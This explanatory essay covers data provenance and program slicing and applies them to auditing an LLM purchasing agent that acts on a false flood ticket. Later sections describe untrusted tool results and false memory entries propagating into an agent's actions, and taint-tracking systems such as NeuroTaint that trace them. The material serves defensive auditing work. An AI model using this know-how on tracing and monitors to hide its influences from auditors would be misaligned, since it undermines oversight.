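The coefficient 2 records that the query found the combination of t and u twice, once in each order. Adding the condition that X and Y differ would correct the rule and give 2tu. The lineage is {t, u} under both rules. But when T7 turns out to be false, setting t to 0 leaves u² under the faulty rule and 0 under the corrected one. Vendor A therefore stays down because of one ticket under the faulty rule, while the wholesaler can order from it again under the corrected rule.

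Exponents can also distort an answer. If t = 0.6, the confidence score for t² is 0.36, as though there had been two doubtful tickets. But if 0.6 is the probability that T7 is true, the faulty rule's conclusion also holds with probability 0.6. An auditor who wants a probability therefore has to drop the exponents first.

### Why one polynomial is enough

It may seem lucky that a single expression can answer so many different questions. The reason is a type of function called a homomorphism. A function h from one semiring to another is a homomorphism if it maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 and satisfies

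h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b) and h(a · b) = h(a) · h(b)

where the operations on the right are those of the second semiring. Green and colleagues prove that such a function can be applied before or after a query with the same result. One can translate the labels on the input rows and run the query, or run the query and translate the labels on the output.

For any choice of values for the variables in a commutative semiring, exactly one homomorphism from the polynomials to that semiring agrees with the choice, and it works by substituting the values and doing the arithmetic. A database can therefore run the query once, store the polynomial, and use it later to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the query ran.

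Green and colleagues' example has two result rows with the polynomials 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If the input table holds five copies of row r and one of row s, setting r = 5 and s = 1 gives 55 and 7, the number of copies of each result row that a database returns when it runs the query on that table. Withdrawing a ticket is also a homomorphism, which maps t to 0 and leaves every other variable unchanged.

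The simpler explanations come from the polynomial by discarding information. Dropping the coefficients from t² + 2tu + u² leaves t² + tu + u². Dropping the exponents as well gives why-provenance, the sets {t}, {t, u} and {u}. Merging these sets gives the lineage, {t, u}. Removing {t, u} from the why-provenance instead, because it contains a smaller witness, leaves the minimal witnesses {t} and {u}. None of these steps can be reversed in general, so a company that stores only lineage can't recover the polynomial.

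Sen, Maniu and Senellart implemented the method in ProvSQL, an extension of the PostgreSQL database system. ProvSQL stores each label as a circuit, a compact form of the expression in which repeated parts occur only once. Users can evaluate the circuit in a semiring of their choice. On databases of several gigabytes, queries with provenance took around two to three times as long as queries without it.

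### What the polynomial gives an auditor

If the wholesaler's query had placed O18, the auditor would have little work to do. T7 and Vendor B's certificate are factors of the same product, so the first route fails if either is missing. The manager's note is a separate term and is enough to produce the result by itself. Setting t to 0 leaves m, so the switch to Vendor B then depends on whether the note really was an order. The auditor can work this out without rerunning the query or having access to the original tables, which may have changed since. Truth maintenance systems, an older technique from AI research, keep a comparable record for a program's beliefs.

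Glavic uses an invented case to show what ordinary audit logs lack compared with provenance. Bob, who administers a bank's database, adds $10,000 to each of his two overdrawn accounts, then takes a cent from every account in the bank to make up the total. His first command selects accounts by state, age and exact balance, using values that match only his own accounts, so it doesn't need his name or social security number. The audit log contains both commands in full, but a reader can't tell from their wording whose money moved. Provenance connects each command to the rows it changed and each new balance to the old one, so the bank can see that only Bob gained and what it has to restore.

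The reverse question, which inputs to remove so that a result disappears, is harder. Every route to the result has to fail. For t · c · s + m, that means removing m and any one of t, c and s, which gives three ways to do it with two deletions. The choice matters because other results may depend on the same rows. Withdrawing Vendor B's certificate, for instance, could affect every product the vendor sells. Cheney and colleagues report that Buneman, Khanna and Tan later proved it is NP-hard to decide whether some choice leaves all other results intact, for queries that combine joins with projections or unions. A fast general method is therefore unlikely to exist.

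### Absent rows

Green and colleagues' original method covers only positive queries, in which adding rows to the database never removes a row from the result. Many business rules do not meet this condition. For example, the wholesaler might want to switch to Vendor B only if it has no open order there already.

One extension adds a cut-off subtraction called monus, written ⊖. It needs an order on the labels, in which a ≤ b means that b = a + c for some c. Then x ⊖ y is the smallest z for which x ≤ y + z. For whole numbers, 5 ⊖ 3 is 2 and 3 ⊖ 5 is 0.

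Suppose Vendor B has an open order labelled o, and the query subtracts vendors with open orders from those that satisfy the first rule. Vendor B's label becomes t · c · s ⊖ o. If every row counts as 1, this is 1 ⊖ 1 = 0, so the query correctly excludes Vendor B.

With polynomials, however, monus works term by term on the coefficients. Since o is not a term in t · c · s, nothing is subtracted and the result is t · c · s. Setting each variable to 1 afterward gives 1, which is wrong. The order of calculation now matters, so one polynomial is no longer guaranteed to be enough. A database can avoid the error by storing the formula with its subtraction sign and evaluating it only after someone chooses the values.

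Specialists have also made mistakes with monus. In *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, to verify the properties of twelve common semirings with this operation. They found errors in earlier papers, including a claim in one that a · (b ⊖ c) always equals a · b ⊖ a · c for polynomials. This fails when a = x + y, b = x and c = y, because the left side is x² + xy and the right side is x². Two queries that a programmer would consider equivalent can therefore produce different labels.

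A more basic difficulty for an auditor is that the label doesn't show that the decision depended on a row being absent. When Vendor B has no open order, the missing row has the label 0, and t · c · s ⊖ 0 simplifies to t · c · s.

*Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (2017) deals with this by giving facts two variables, one for their presence and one for their absence. If o stands for an open order with Vendor B, ō stands for there being none, and the product o · ō is always 0, because both cannot be true. Before computing anything, the software rewrites the rule so that "not" applies only to single facts. Vendor B's label then becomes:

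t · c · s · ō + m

The absence of an order now appears in the polynomial like any other reason. If an overlooked order turns up, the auditor sets ō to 0, which leaves m. He and Yu's tokens also record an empty search, but only the polynomial shows that the empty result mattered to the first route and not to the second. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (2026) constructs versions of several provenance semirings with paired variables but omits lineage, which doesn't fit the construction neatly.

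Explaining why a result is missing can take a lot of space. *PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) uses a table of train connections and a query for pairs of cities that have no direct train but can be reached with exactly one change. New York to Seattle is in the result because a traveller can change in either Washington or Chicago, and the explanation for each route includes the missing direct train. To explain why Seattle to New York is not in the result, the system tries each of the four cities in the database as the place to change and lists which connection is missing each time. The list is finite only because the system assumes that no other cities exist.

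### Totals and loops

Totals such as the stock figure need an extension of the semiring method, which keeps each amount paired with its label. If the 40 units came from a delivery of 25, labelled d, and another of 15, labelled e, the total is recorded roughly as 25 · d + 15 · e. If the second delivery turns out never to have arrived, setting e to 0 gives the corrected total of 25.

A rule usually compares a total with a threshold, such as "reorder if stock is below 50". In SQL, the standard query language, conditions on totals go into a HAVING clause. The earlier method wrote the whole comparison into the label as an unsolved formula, which nobody could evaluate further for some purposes, including probabilities.

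The new method of Sen, Karmakar and colleagues considers every selection of the rows behind the total, keeps those that pass the test and adds up their labels. The buyer's demand for two reports is a simple case if the programmer writes it as a count. With two tickets, only the selection containing both passes, and the label is t · u. With three tickets, any selection of two or more passes. The result then matches that of a correct self-join, provided the semiring has certain properties. Six of the twelve semirings in their list have these properties, including the arithmetic of maxima and products.

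Each additional row doubles the number of selections, so checking them all is infeasible for a total over thousands of deliveries. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues give faster algorithms for counts, sums, minima and maxima, though some work only in particular cases. Sen, Maniu and Senellart wrote in 2025 that totals calculated from other totals had no clear definition that would work in every semiring.

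Rules that refer to themselves are also a problem. Suppose a vendor counts as down if any vendor it buys from is down, and two vendors buy from each other. The query can apply the rule back and forth between them any number of times, and each repetition gives a new derivation. Green and colleagues allow infinite sums for such queries. Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog*, object that giving an answer infinitely many derivations may be neither natural nor informative. They compare several alternatives, such as counting only derivations in which no fact helps to derive itself.

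### Provenance that no semiring can express

Semiring labels can't capture where-provenance. Cheney and colleagues prove this with a two-column table and a query that swaps the column names. In a version adapted to orders, one column names the vendor that sends the goods, the other names the vendor that sends the bill, and both contain "Vendor B". The row looks the same after the swap, and any semiring gives it the same label because labels belong to whole rows. But the value in the first column now comes from the second, which an auditor tracing a wrong billing address would want to know.

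The same survey lists other kinds of provenance that don't fit the semiring framework, or that nobody has yet made fit. One is dependency provenance, which developed from program slicing and tracks which parts of the input each part of the output depends on.

### A rule that nobody wrote down

All of these methods start from a written query, and most give results that depend on how it is written. Cheney and colleagues compare two queries that return the same rows from every possible database. One returns a table, and the other first joins the table with itself. In their example, a row has the label t under the first query and t² + t · t′ under the second, where t′ is another row of the table. Lineage and why-provenance also differ between the two queries.

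Minimal witnesses are the exception because their definition refers only to what a query returns on smaller databases. Anyone who can run the query could find them without reading it, which makes them a natural starting point for tests on a model. But Cheney and colleagues prove their results for positive queries, where a witness remains a witness when rows are added. A model may lack this property, since one that cancels O17 after reading T7 might not do so if its context also contained a correction.

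A programmer wrote the two rules at the start of this example, but nobody wrote down how the model in the wholesaler's real agent should combine T7, the stock figure and the rest of its context. Let k stand for the report of 40 units in stock. The model may have ordered from Vendor B because Vendor A was down and stock was low, which would make the label of O18 t · k. Or low stock may have been reason enough to order more from some vendor, with the flood as a separate reason, which would make the label t + k. The five lines of the log are the same in both cases, but setting t to 0 gives 0 in the first and k in the second, so O18 loses its support only in the first.

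Software could treat the whole model call as a single operation and give its output a standard label. If it multiplied the labels of everything in the context, withdrawing any item, including the description of the email tool, would leave O18 unsupported. If it added the labels, O18 would remain supported until every item had been withdrawn. Asking the model to write out its rule would produce a polynomial for the rule it wrote, but would not establish whether the model had followed that rule.

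The wholesaler could also move part of the decision back into a query. The model would read tickets and enter facts such as "Vendor A is down" in a table, and the query would apply the two written rules to choose the vendor. ProvSQL could then trace O18 back to that entry exactly, but not to the words of T7, because the model would still have turned those words into the entry.

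## Program slicing and the difference between syntactic and semantic dependence

A semiring polynomial can explain a query's result exactly, because a query combines rows in only a few fixed ways. Most software also has loops, conditionals and variables that change. When such a program produces a wrong value, the programmer wants to know which lines could be responsible. In 1981 Mark Weiser described program slicing, a method for finding those lines. A slice is a program with lines deleted that still behaves like the original in one chosen respect. *Abstract Program Slicing* (Mastroeni and Zanardini, 2016) calls the description of that respect the slicing criterion. It usually names some variables and a line at which their values matter.

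### Slices of an eight-line program

Suppose a programmer had written the wholesaler's morning run as ordinary code, with a rule that tops up product P to 240 units:

```
1  flooded = ticket_reports_flood(T7)
2  stock = units_in_stock(P)
3  vendor = "Vendor A"
4  if flooded:
5      vendor = "Vendor B"
6      send_email(customer, "two-day delay")
7  quantity = 240 - stock
8  place_order(vendor, P, quantity)
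```

Line 8 has a data dependence on line 7 because it uses the quantity that line 7 computed. It also has data dependences on lines 3 and 5, since either may have set the vendor. Lines 5 and 6 have a control dependence on line 4 because its test determines whether they run. The program dependence graph has an arrow for each of these links. A backward slice contains every line from which following the arrows leads to the criterion, and a forward slice contains every line reached by following the arrows from a starting point.

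| Slice | Other lines it contains |
|---|---|
| Backward from the vendor in line 8 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Backward from the quantity in line 8 | 2, 7 |
| Forward from the ticket in line 1 | 4, 5, 6, 8 |
| Forward from the stock figure in line 2 | 7, 8 |

The graph connects the order to T7 through the test in line 4, although the order repeats nothing from the ticket. The email is in the ticket's forward slice for the same reason. Its text is fixed, but the customer would have received nothing if the ticket had not reported a flood.

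These slices are static, meaning they come from the code alone and cover every path the program could take, whereas a dynamic slice covers a single run. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, credits Agrawal and Horgan (1990) with dependence graphs that have a separate node for each execution of a statement, so a line that runs a hundred times in a loop gets a hundred nodes. Both kinds are still in use. *CausalRepair* (2026) uses static slices of a failing test and dynamic slices of the source code to select the lines to give a language model for repairing a bug.

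On the morning of the flood report, the dynamic slice for the vendor contains lines 1, 4 and 5. Line 3 drops out because line 5 replaced its value. On a morning without a flood report, line 5 never runs, and the dynamic slice is line 3 alone, because line 3 sets the vendor and is outside the test. But the choice of Vendor A still depended on the ticket, because a flood report would have changed it. Simple dynamic slices like these miss dependence on events that could have happened but didn't, which matters to an auditor who asks why an agent stayed with a vendor.

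### A path in the graph or a difference in the outcome

One line has a syntactic dependence on another if the graph contains a path between them. It has a semantic dependence if changing the first thing can change the second. A single assignment is enough to separate the two:

```
x = y - y
```

The graph has an arrow from y to x, but x is 0 whatever the value of y.

Podgurski and Clarke proved in 1990 that wherever there is a semantic dependence, there is also a path in the dependence graph, but a path does not guarantee a semantic dependence. A programmer can therefore rule out any line that has no path to the wrong value, but the remaining lines may not have affected it either. For programs that may run forever, the theorem needs a broad notion of control dependence, in which a line also depends on whether an earlier loop ever ends. With the ordinary notion, the theorem covers only effects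 that show up after finitely many steps.

Syntactic dependences form chains by definition, but semantic ones may not. Cheney (2006), in *A Logical Approach to Data Provenance*, gives a two-line counterexample, which in the wholesaler's terms might be:

```
routine_check = not flooded
reorder = routine_check or flooded
```

The first line's result depends on the ticket. The second line's result depends on the first line's, because when "flooded" is false, changing "routine_check" changes "reorder". But together the two lines set "reorder" to true whatever the ticket contains. The same can happen with an agent. Suppose the auditor had established that T7 led the agent to cancel O17 and that the cancellation led it to place O18. O18 might still not depend on T7, because the agent might have placed the same order for another reason without the ticket.

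*Abstract Semantic Dependency* (Cousot, 2019) precisely defines semantic dependence for programs. Variable y at a certain line depends on the starting value of x if two executions exist that start with the same values for every variable except x and give y different values at that line. If the line runs repeatedly, the two sequences of values must differ at some position. The definition therefore involves at least two executions, while a log records only one.

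An auditor might make some of the definition's choices differently. If a line runs in one execution and never in the other, Cousot follows the custom among compiler writers and does not count this as a difference. Security researchers often do count it. By Cousot's definition, the text of the email in line 6 does not depend on T7, because it is the same whenever the line runs. But the auditor wants to know whether the email would have gone out at all, and so has to count a line that runs in only one execution as a difference.

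Cousot also assumes that the same starting values always lead to the same execution, which isn't true of a language model. If two runs with the same T7 led to different vendors, the choice of vendor would depend on T7 under a literal reading of the definition. For agents, an auditor has to compare probabilities instead, and can estimate them only from repeated runs.

Even for ordinary programs, no algorithm can compute all semantic dependences exactly. Cousot therefore uses abstract interpretation, a method that replaces exact values with coarser descriptions and keeps any error on a chosen side. One can compute definite dependences, a list that may be too short, or potential dependences, a list that may be too long. Cousot computes the second. Being correct in this sense is easy, since a list of every pair of variables can't omit anything, so the useful work lies in shortening the list.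 Cousot's example is:

```
y = x
y = y - x
```

An analysis that examines one line at a time reports that the final value of y depends on x. Combining it with an analysis that tracks linear equations removes this false dependence by showing that y always ends at 0.

Mastroeni and Zanardini shorten slices further by asking less precise questions. Their example has five lines:

```
1  a = 1
2  b = b + 1
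3  c = c + 2
4  e = e + 1
5  d = 2*c + b + a - a
```

An ordinary slice for the final value of d deletes only line 4. A semantic slice also deletes line 1, because a − a is 0 for any a. If the programmer needs to know only whether d is odd or even, the slice can also delete line 3, since 2c is always even. Mastroeni and Zanardini call the result an abstract slice. Similarly, an auditor can ask a less precise question, such as why an agent sent an email rather than why it used that exact wording. The decision to send the email could depend only on the ticket, even if the wording depended on much of the agent's context.

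### The protein that weighed −700

Cheney, Ahmed and Acar (2007), in *Provenance as Dependency Analysis*, applied these ideas to databases. A program slice identifies parts of the program, whereas they wanted to identify the parts of the input data on which a result depends. Their example is a database of proteins and the chemical reactions in which they take part, and a query that computes the average molecular weight of the proteins in each reaction. The relevant data are:

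| Protein | Weight | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| p1, thioredoxin | 11.8 | r1, r2 |
| p2, flavodoxin | 19.7 | r1 |
| p4, ArgR | −700 | r2 |

The average for r1 is 15.75. The average for r2 is negative, which is impossible for a weight. (The paper prints −338.2, although 11.8 and −700 average −344.1.) The wrong average depends on both 11.8 and −700, and also on the ID fields that the query compares to match proteins with reactions, including IDs in rows that were not used to compute the average. For example, the database stores the pairing of flavodoxin with r1 in its own row, and changing r1 to r2 there would add flavodoxin's weight to the wrong average. The result's lineage would omit that row because it did not contribute to the result.

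The protein names make no difference. Cheney and colleagues also call the reaction names irrelevant, but this is a mistake, because the query groups its results by reaction name. Giving r1 and r2 the same name would merge their proteins into one average.

To make this precise, Cheney and colleagues attach a different colour to each part of the input. A colour-tracking version of the query then attaches a set of colours to each part of its output. Write γ ≡c γ′ if the databases γ and γ′ are equal except at parts coloured c. The tracking query F is dependency-correct if, for every colour c,

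if γ ≡c γ′, then F(γ) ≡c F(γ′).

So changing the part of the input coloured c can change only the parts of the output that also carry c. If the −700 is red and an output field has no red, correcting the −700 can't affect that field. A red field may change or stay the same, and the colours don't predict its new value.

A query that puts every colour on every output satisfies the definition but gives the user no information. A correct query is more informative when it attaches fewer colours. Suppose a function returns y when x is 0 and x + 1 otherwise. When x is 0, the result needs the colours of both inputs, because changing either could change it. When x is 5, the result needs only the colour of x, because changing y alone would not affect it.

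No algorithm can find the smallest correct set of colours for every query. A query whose result is always the same needs no colours, so the algorithm would have to recognise all such queries. Cheney and colleagues show why this is impossible. They combine any two queries into a new one that returns true if the two give the same answer or if an unrelated yes-or-no input y is true. The new query can't always return false, because y may be true, so its result is constant only if it is always true. That happens exactly when the two original queries agree on every database. An algorithm that recognised constant queries could therefore decide whether any two queries are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in general for the language they use.

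Cheney had found a similar obstacle in simple arithmetic. Suppose a program multiplies x by 1 if a polynomial in some other inputs equals zero, and by 0 otherwise. The output depends on x only if the polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

Cheney and colleagues offer two approximations, both of which may attach too many colours but never too few. The dynamic one carries colours through the query as it runs. A sum gets the colours of everything added. The result of a conditional gets the colours of its test whichever branch the query takes, so this method keeps the dependence on the ticket that the dynamic slice omitted on the morning without a flood. A plain count of rows gets no colours from the fields, because changing a field's value doesn't change the number of rows. Subtracting a table from itself always leaves an empty table,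 but the method still gives the result all the table's colours, much like the arrow from y to x in y − y.

The static approximation assigns colours to whole columns without reading the data. For a query that groups by column A and adds up column B, it marks the first output column as dependent on A and the second as dependent on both. Cheney and colleagues suggest starting with this analysis, which takes less computation and may be enough to point a user to the faulty column. They would then track individual values only where it finds a possible dependence. They built a small prototype that highlights the relevant parts of a table, but had not tried the method on large databases.

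In a follow-up, *Provenance Traces*, Cheney, Acar and Ahmed (2008) recorded the execution of a query in enough detail to slice the record itself. They proved that their traces have consistency, meaning that a trace correctly describes what happened, and fidelity, meaning that it also explains how the query would behave if its input changed. An agent's trace can be consistent, but it lacks fidelity because it records only the input and output text of each model call.

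### Slicing an agent's trace

An auditor can nevertheless slice an agent's trace by treating each model call and each tool call as a statement. The argument then runs:

1. A backward slice keeps whatever a step in the slice has read.
2. A model call reads its whole context.
3. The context of each later call contains the outputs of all earlier steps.
4. Therefore, the backward slice of a late action is the whole run up to that action.

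In the wholesaler's run, the slice of the email contains all four earlier steps, and it would contain the office printer ticket too if the agent had opened it. If each model call and its tool call count as one step, a run of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for the wholesaler's five steps and 4,950 for a run of a hundred. Zhao points out that n therefore determines both the number of links and the length of the longest chain, so the graph contains no information beyond the length of the run.

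*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding and repairing the causes of agents' failures, adopts this graph as its formal model. In this model, each step depends on all the steps before it, so changing one step means running every later step again. Its software, however, records links from a reasoning step only to the previous reasoning step and to the observations the step refers to. This smaller graph is more useful to read, but it misses the link if the agent relied on a result without referring to it.

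The first premise counts everything a step reads as something its output depends on. This is a safe rule for ordinary programs, and Cheney recommends it as a simple approximation when exact answers can't be obtained. However, it can add false dependencies. The expression y − y reads y, but its result is always zero, so anyone who inspects the line can delete the arrow from y. Readers can't find false arrows this way in the trace of a model call, because it has no equivalent line to inspect.

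A strict semantic test might not give a short list of dependencies either. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) notes that a model's output is conditioned on its context, so what a developer includes, omits or reorders has a causal effect on the result. If deleting the email tool's description lowered the probability of choosing Vendor B from 97% to 96.9%, the choice would depend on that description by the strict definition. An auditor would do better to ask a less precise question, as in abstract slicing, such as whether the deletion would change the vendor the model is most likely to choose.

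Links drawn from logged access are much sparser than the full graph. Zhao recovered them for six collections of agent runs involving databases, code and websites by joining steps that touched the same file, row or identifier. The median run in each collection had between 0.1% and 1.8% of all possible links. But such a link records "shared access to a resource, not proven reliance". In one collection, the trace did not show which earlier reads a database write had used, so Zhao linked the write to all of them.

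Zhao also tested whether the recovered links help predict which runs fail. As a control, Zhao rewired the links to other earlier steps while keeping the number of links per step. Averaged over the six collections, the real links predicted failure no better than the rewired ones. The test had limited power because two of the four measurements given to the predictor depend only on the number of links, so rewiring could not change them. The result doesn't show that the links are wrong, but it gives an auditor little reason to trust them.

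The second premise is true by definition, but the model may use some parts of its context more than others. According to *LLM-as-Code* (2026), models recall material less well in long contexts and attend less to early information as the context grows. If T7 had been the first of eighty tool results, it would still belong to the slice of the last action, but it might have had little influence on that action.

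### Trimmed contexts, sub-agents and fixed plans

The third premise often fails because many agents don't carry their whole history forward. *ContextWeaver* (2026) compares its method with an agent that keeps only its last six observations. In one comparison, the task was to change two files in the web browser qutebrowser. The agent with the short window read the relevant parts of both files within 30 steps, but lost them from its context and kept searching for them again. In one run, 33 of its 110 steps repeated an earlier read command word for word, and it reached its cost limit without editing anything. The paper's method keeps the material that the current step seems to depend on, and it completed the task in all three runs.

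A short window removes many direct links. If each of 110 steps read only the six before it, the trace would have 639 links instead of 5,995. The slice of the last action would still be the whole run, because step 110 would read the output of step 104, which would have read that of step 98, and so on back to the beginning. Replacing old messages with a summary also removes direct links but keeps the messages in the slice, because the model read them to write the summary. An early result leaves the slice only if the software drops it before any surviving step has read it. In the wholesaler's run, removing ticket T7 after step 3 would not take it out of the slice, since the agent had already cancelled O17 with the ticket in its context.

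But semantic dependence doesn't always pass along a chain, so the whole-run slice of an agent with a short window may consist mostly of false links. *ContextRender* (2026) offers a narrower rule for deciding what to keep. It links an earlier tool result to a later step if the step reuses a value that the result introduced. Applied to a finished run, this rule would miss the flood report, as the strict rule in *AGENTTRAILS* does. But if the software uses the rule to build the context, whatever is left out can't directly affect the next model call, even if it should have been kept.

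Sub-agents divide the history among several contexts. Zhao describes how MetaGPT, a framework in which agents take on different roles, gives each role only the kinds of document it subscribes to. Suppose the wholesaler's main agent had delegated the email with the instruction "tell the customer there is a two-day delay". The sub-agent's context would contain little else, but its instruction came from the main agent, which had read ticket T7, so the slice still leads back to the ticket. If, before opening T7, the main agent had sent another sub-agent to count the stock, no chain would lead from the ticket to that sub-agent's report, and the auditor could exclude the report as long as the trace was complete.

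In some designs, a program also controls the order of steps. *LLM-as-Code* contrasts these designs with agents whose model decides what to do next and therefore needs the entire history on every turn. When a program controls the steps, each model call can receive just the text it needs. The eight-line program would become such an agent if line 1 sent T7 to a model and asked only whether the ticket reports a flood. Ordinary slicing would then work for the other seven lines, putting the order and the email in the ticket's forward slice and leaving the quantity out. However, the program could not respond to a ticket reporting something its programmer had not foreseen, such as a strike.

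### Dependence that the log omits

Podgurski and Clarke's theorem lets an analyst rule out anything with no path to an action in the dependence graph, but only if the graph contains every data and control dependence. Even for ordinary programs, recording them all can add a lot of overhead. *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (2025) notes that some slicing tools therefore log only selected events, or replace the inner workings of library code with a prepared summary. The paper's tool, RecovSlicing, uses a language model to infer the missing dependences from a partial record. The inferred dependences may be wrong, but without them a slice can miss the faulty line.

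An agent's tools can have effects that its logs don't record. *From Trace to Fix* (Huang and Lim, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to recover records from an SQLite database. Six of the records existed only in a separate file of recent changes. Near the start of the run, the agent issued a command that looked like a successful read, and SQLite deleted that file without showing an error. The file was already gone when the agent tried to back it up a few steps later, and the run timed out after 97 tool calls. If a trace lists that command only as a read, it contains no link from the command to the missing records, even though the failure depended on it.

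The agent's memory is another possible gap. If the wholesaler's agent saved a note that Vendor A was unreliable and a new run retrieved it a month later, a log of the new run alone would not lead back to T7. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tracks content from the context into tools and memory and back. It compares meaning as well as wording, so it can recognise a passage that the agent has summarised or rewritten.

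No such system can trace content through a person unless someone records what the person did. Suppose the customer reads about the two-day delay and buys product P elsewhere. The next morning, a new run of the agent finds more stock than usual and orders less. Its log contains the standing instruction, the stock figure and the smaller order, so the slice of that order is the entire run. That slice doesn't include T7, although without the false flood report the customer would have stayed and the agent would have ordered more.

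## Links between actions that leave no shared data

Order O18 and the false ticket T7 share no identifier or number. The wholesaler's log connects them only through the model's context, which connects O18 equally to everything else the model had read. To narrow down what may have influenced O18, an auditor has to know what kinds of link a model's reasoning can create. There are at least seven kinds, and a purchasing agent could produce all of them within a few weeks.

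### Restated content and unmentioned reasons

Suppose the agent's email had told the customer that "our usual supplier has water in its factory". This means the same as the report in T7 but shares none of its words, so a search for repeated text would miss it. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, therefore defines lineage more broadly than shared strings. It links two results if one summarises, decodes or was otherwise influenced by the other. The definition covers this email, but somebody still has to judge whether the email's claim came from T7 or from elsewhere.

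An input can also determine which tool the agent calls without appearing in any argument. The only argument of cancel_order was O17, which came from the stock check, while the reason for cancelling presumably came from the ticket. Wang and colleagues define two separate relations. An item "triggers" a step if the step would not have happened without it, and a step "depends on" an item if the step's arguments would have been different without it. T7 may have triggered the cancellation. It may have changed only the vendor for O18, because low stock could have led the agent to order more even without T7.

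An agent's action can also depend on who reports a fact. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, kept the task, the statement, its position and the policy fixed and changed only the authority of the statement's source. Across 450 tasks, the trusted and untrusted versions led to different actions in 5.4% of the cases the paper classes as competing and 1.7% of those it classes as supporting. The effect is small, but comparing texts could not detect it, because the statement is identical in both versions. Likewise, the model might have acted on T7 only because the ticket came from the head of purchasing.

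### Notes and missing facts

Suppose a later run reads the agent's saved note that Vendor A is unreliable, buys from Vendor B and saves a second note, "Vendor B is our regular source for P". The second note is also a consequence of T7, but it mentions neither Vendor A nor a flood.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark on false content in agents' memory, measures these two effects separately. Persistence means the original entry stays in memory. Propagation means a later run writes the content into new entries or into old ones that were previously sound. If a clerk deleted the first note, persistence would end, but the second note would still steer orders to Vendor B. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label for outside content to the memory entry, so the label remains after the session ends. An auditor could find both notes this way if the second inherited a label that identified T7.

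A missing fact can also be a reason. The agent may have believed T7 partly because Vendor A hadn't sent a message saying that deliveries would continue. If the agent searched for such a message, the log contains an empty result, which He and Yu's tokens would record. If it never searched, the log has no record of the message's absence, even though one call to Vendor A might have prevented the episode. *ACCORD* (2026) describes agents that skip a lookup when they are confident enough in their expectations, even if those expectations don't fit the situation.

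*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) studies missing facts by deleting selected ones from tool results, and reading again doesn't bring them back. In one version, the agent can call a separate tool that returns everything deleted. The experimenters can then see whether an agent looks for the evidence, acts without it, or refuses an action that the evidence would have permitted. They know which facts are missing because they removed them, whereas an auditor with only a log would first have to think of the call that the agent didn't make.

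### Joint conclusions and common plans

The model may have needed both the flood report and the low stock figure to place order O18, a joint dependence written t · k in semiring provenance. But the call that placed the order doesn't contain the stock figure, 40.

Agreement between documents can also mislead an auditor. Suppose the agent read T7, searched the news for floods and found a report of a flooded plant. The helpdesk had confused two plants, so the report could be accurate but describe the other plant. The log would then contain two documents that seem to confirm each other, although the agent searched for floods only because of T7. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026) warns against treating such observations as independent. It suggests linking each observation to the query that produced it, and each query to the hypothesis behind it, but presents this as a research agenda, not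 a working system.

Unlike all of these, a common cause links two actions without making either depend on the other. After reading T7, the model may have decided to move product P to Vendor B, and both cancelled O17 and placed O18 for that reason. It would then have placed O18 even if O17 had stayed open. Alternatively, the model may have placed O18 because the cancellation left the wholesaler 200 units short, in which case O18 did depend on the cancellation.

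The log is the same in both cases. Removing ticket T7 wouldn't distinguish the two explanations either, since both actions might disappear whichever one is right. A tester would have to leave the ticket in place, prevent the cancellation and see whether the agent still placed the order. Similarly, Wang and colleagues exclude chronological sequence from their list of relations because two adjacent steps in a log need not depend on each other.

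Actions in an agent's log probably often have a common cause, because one instruction can produce many actions. The instruction to keep P in stock may lead the agent to check the stock every morning and place an order on some mornings. Over a year, the checks and orders would be strongly correlated, even if on some days the model ordered because of a ticket and ignored the stock figure.

### Knowledge from training

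T7 reports a flood but doesn't mention deliveries. The model added the premise that a flooded plant can't ship goods, presumably from its training. No log of the run contains this knowledge because it is stored in the model's weights (the numbers fixed during training), which nobody can read as a list of facts.

An auditor may then attribute to a document something the model learned in training. If a handbook in the context also stated that floods stop deliveries, it would look like the source of the premise whether or not it had any effect. Wang and colleagues do not count a claim as derived from a document in the context if the model produced the claim from what it learned in training. The rule is clear, but an auditor has to know where the claim came from to apply it.

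### NeuroTaint's three kinds of flow

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, tries to recover several of these links from an agent's log. It builds on taint analysis, a security technique that marks data from untrusted places and follows the marks to sensitive operations. The user lists the sources, which are tools whose results may be untrusted, and the sinks, which are tools whose use has consequences. For the wholesaler, read_ticket would be a source, and cancel_order, place_order and send_email would be sinks.

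| Class of flow | Definition | Wholesaler's case |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit content propagation | The sink's arguments contain source content, copied or reworded | The email about water in the factory |
| Implicit control influence | The source affects whether or how the agent calls the sink, but its content is not in the arguments | The cancellation of O17 |
| Asynchronous provenance reuse | The source and sink are in different sessions, or stored memory lies between them | The note about Vendor A |

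These classes overlap, although *Ghost in the Agent* calls them orthogonal. Asynchronous reuse describes how content arrives, while the other two describe its effect. When a later run retrieves the note about Vendor A, NeuroTaint reports a flow only if it also finds one of those two effects.

NeuroTaint's provenance graph has a node for each tool call, with the call's arguments, session and marks. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the marks with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the entry. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stores a revenue forecast on day 1 and uses it in a report on day 4. The graph connects the report to the original document, even though the second session's log begins with an ordinary memory lookup.

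For each sink, the graph supplies the sources that could have reached it. NeuroTaint then compares the text of each source with the sink's arguments, in four stages:

1. It adds a unique random code to the source's text and checks whether the code turns up in the sink.
2. It finds the longest sequence that the two texts share in the same order and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
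3. It converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. For embeddings a and b, the similarity is a · b / (|a| |b|), the cosine of the angle between them. The threshold is 0.60 in general and 0.85 for content retrieved from memory.
4. It splits a long source into groups of sentences and compares each group separately, so that one relevant paragraph isn't lost in a long page.

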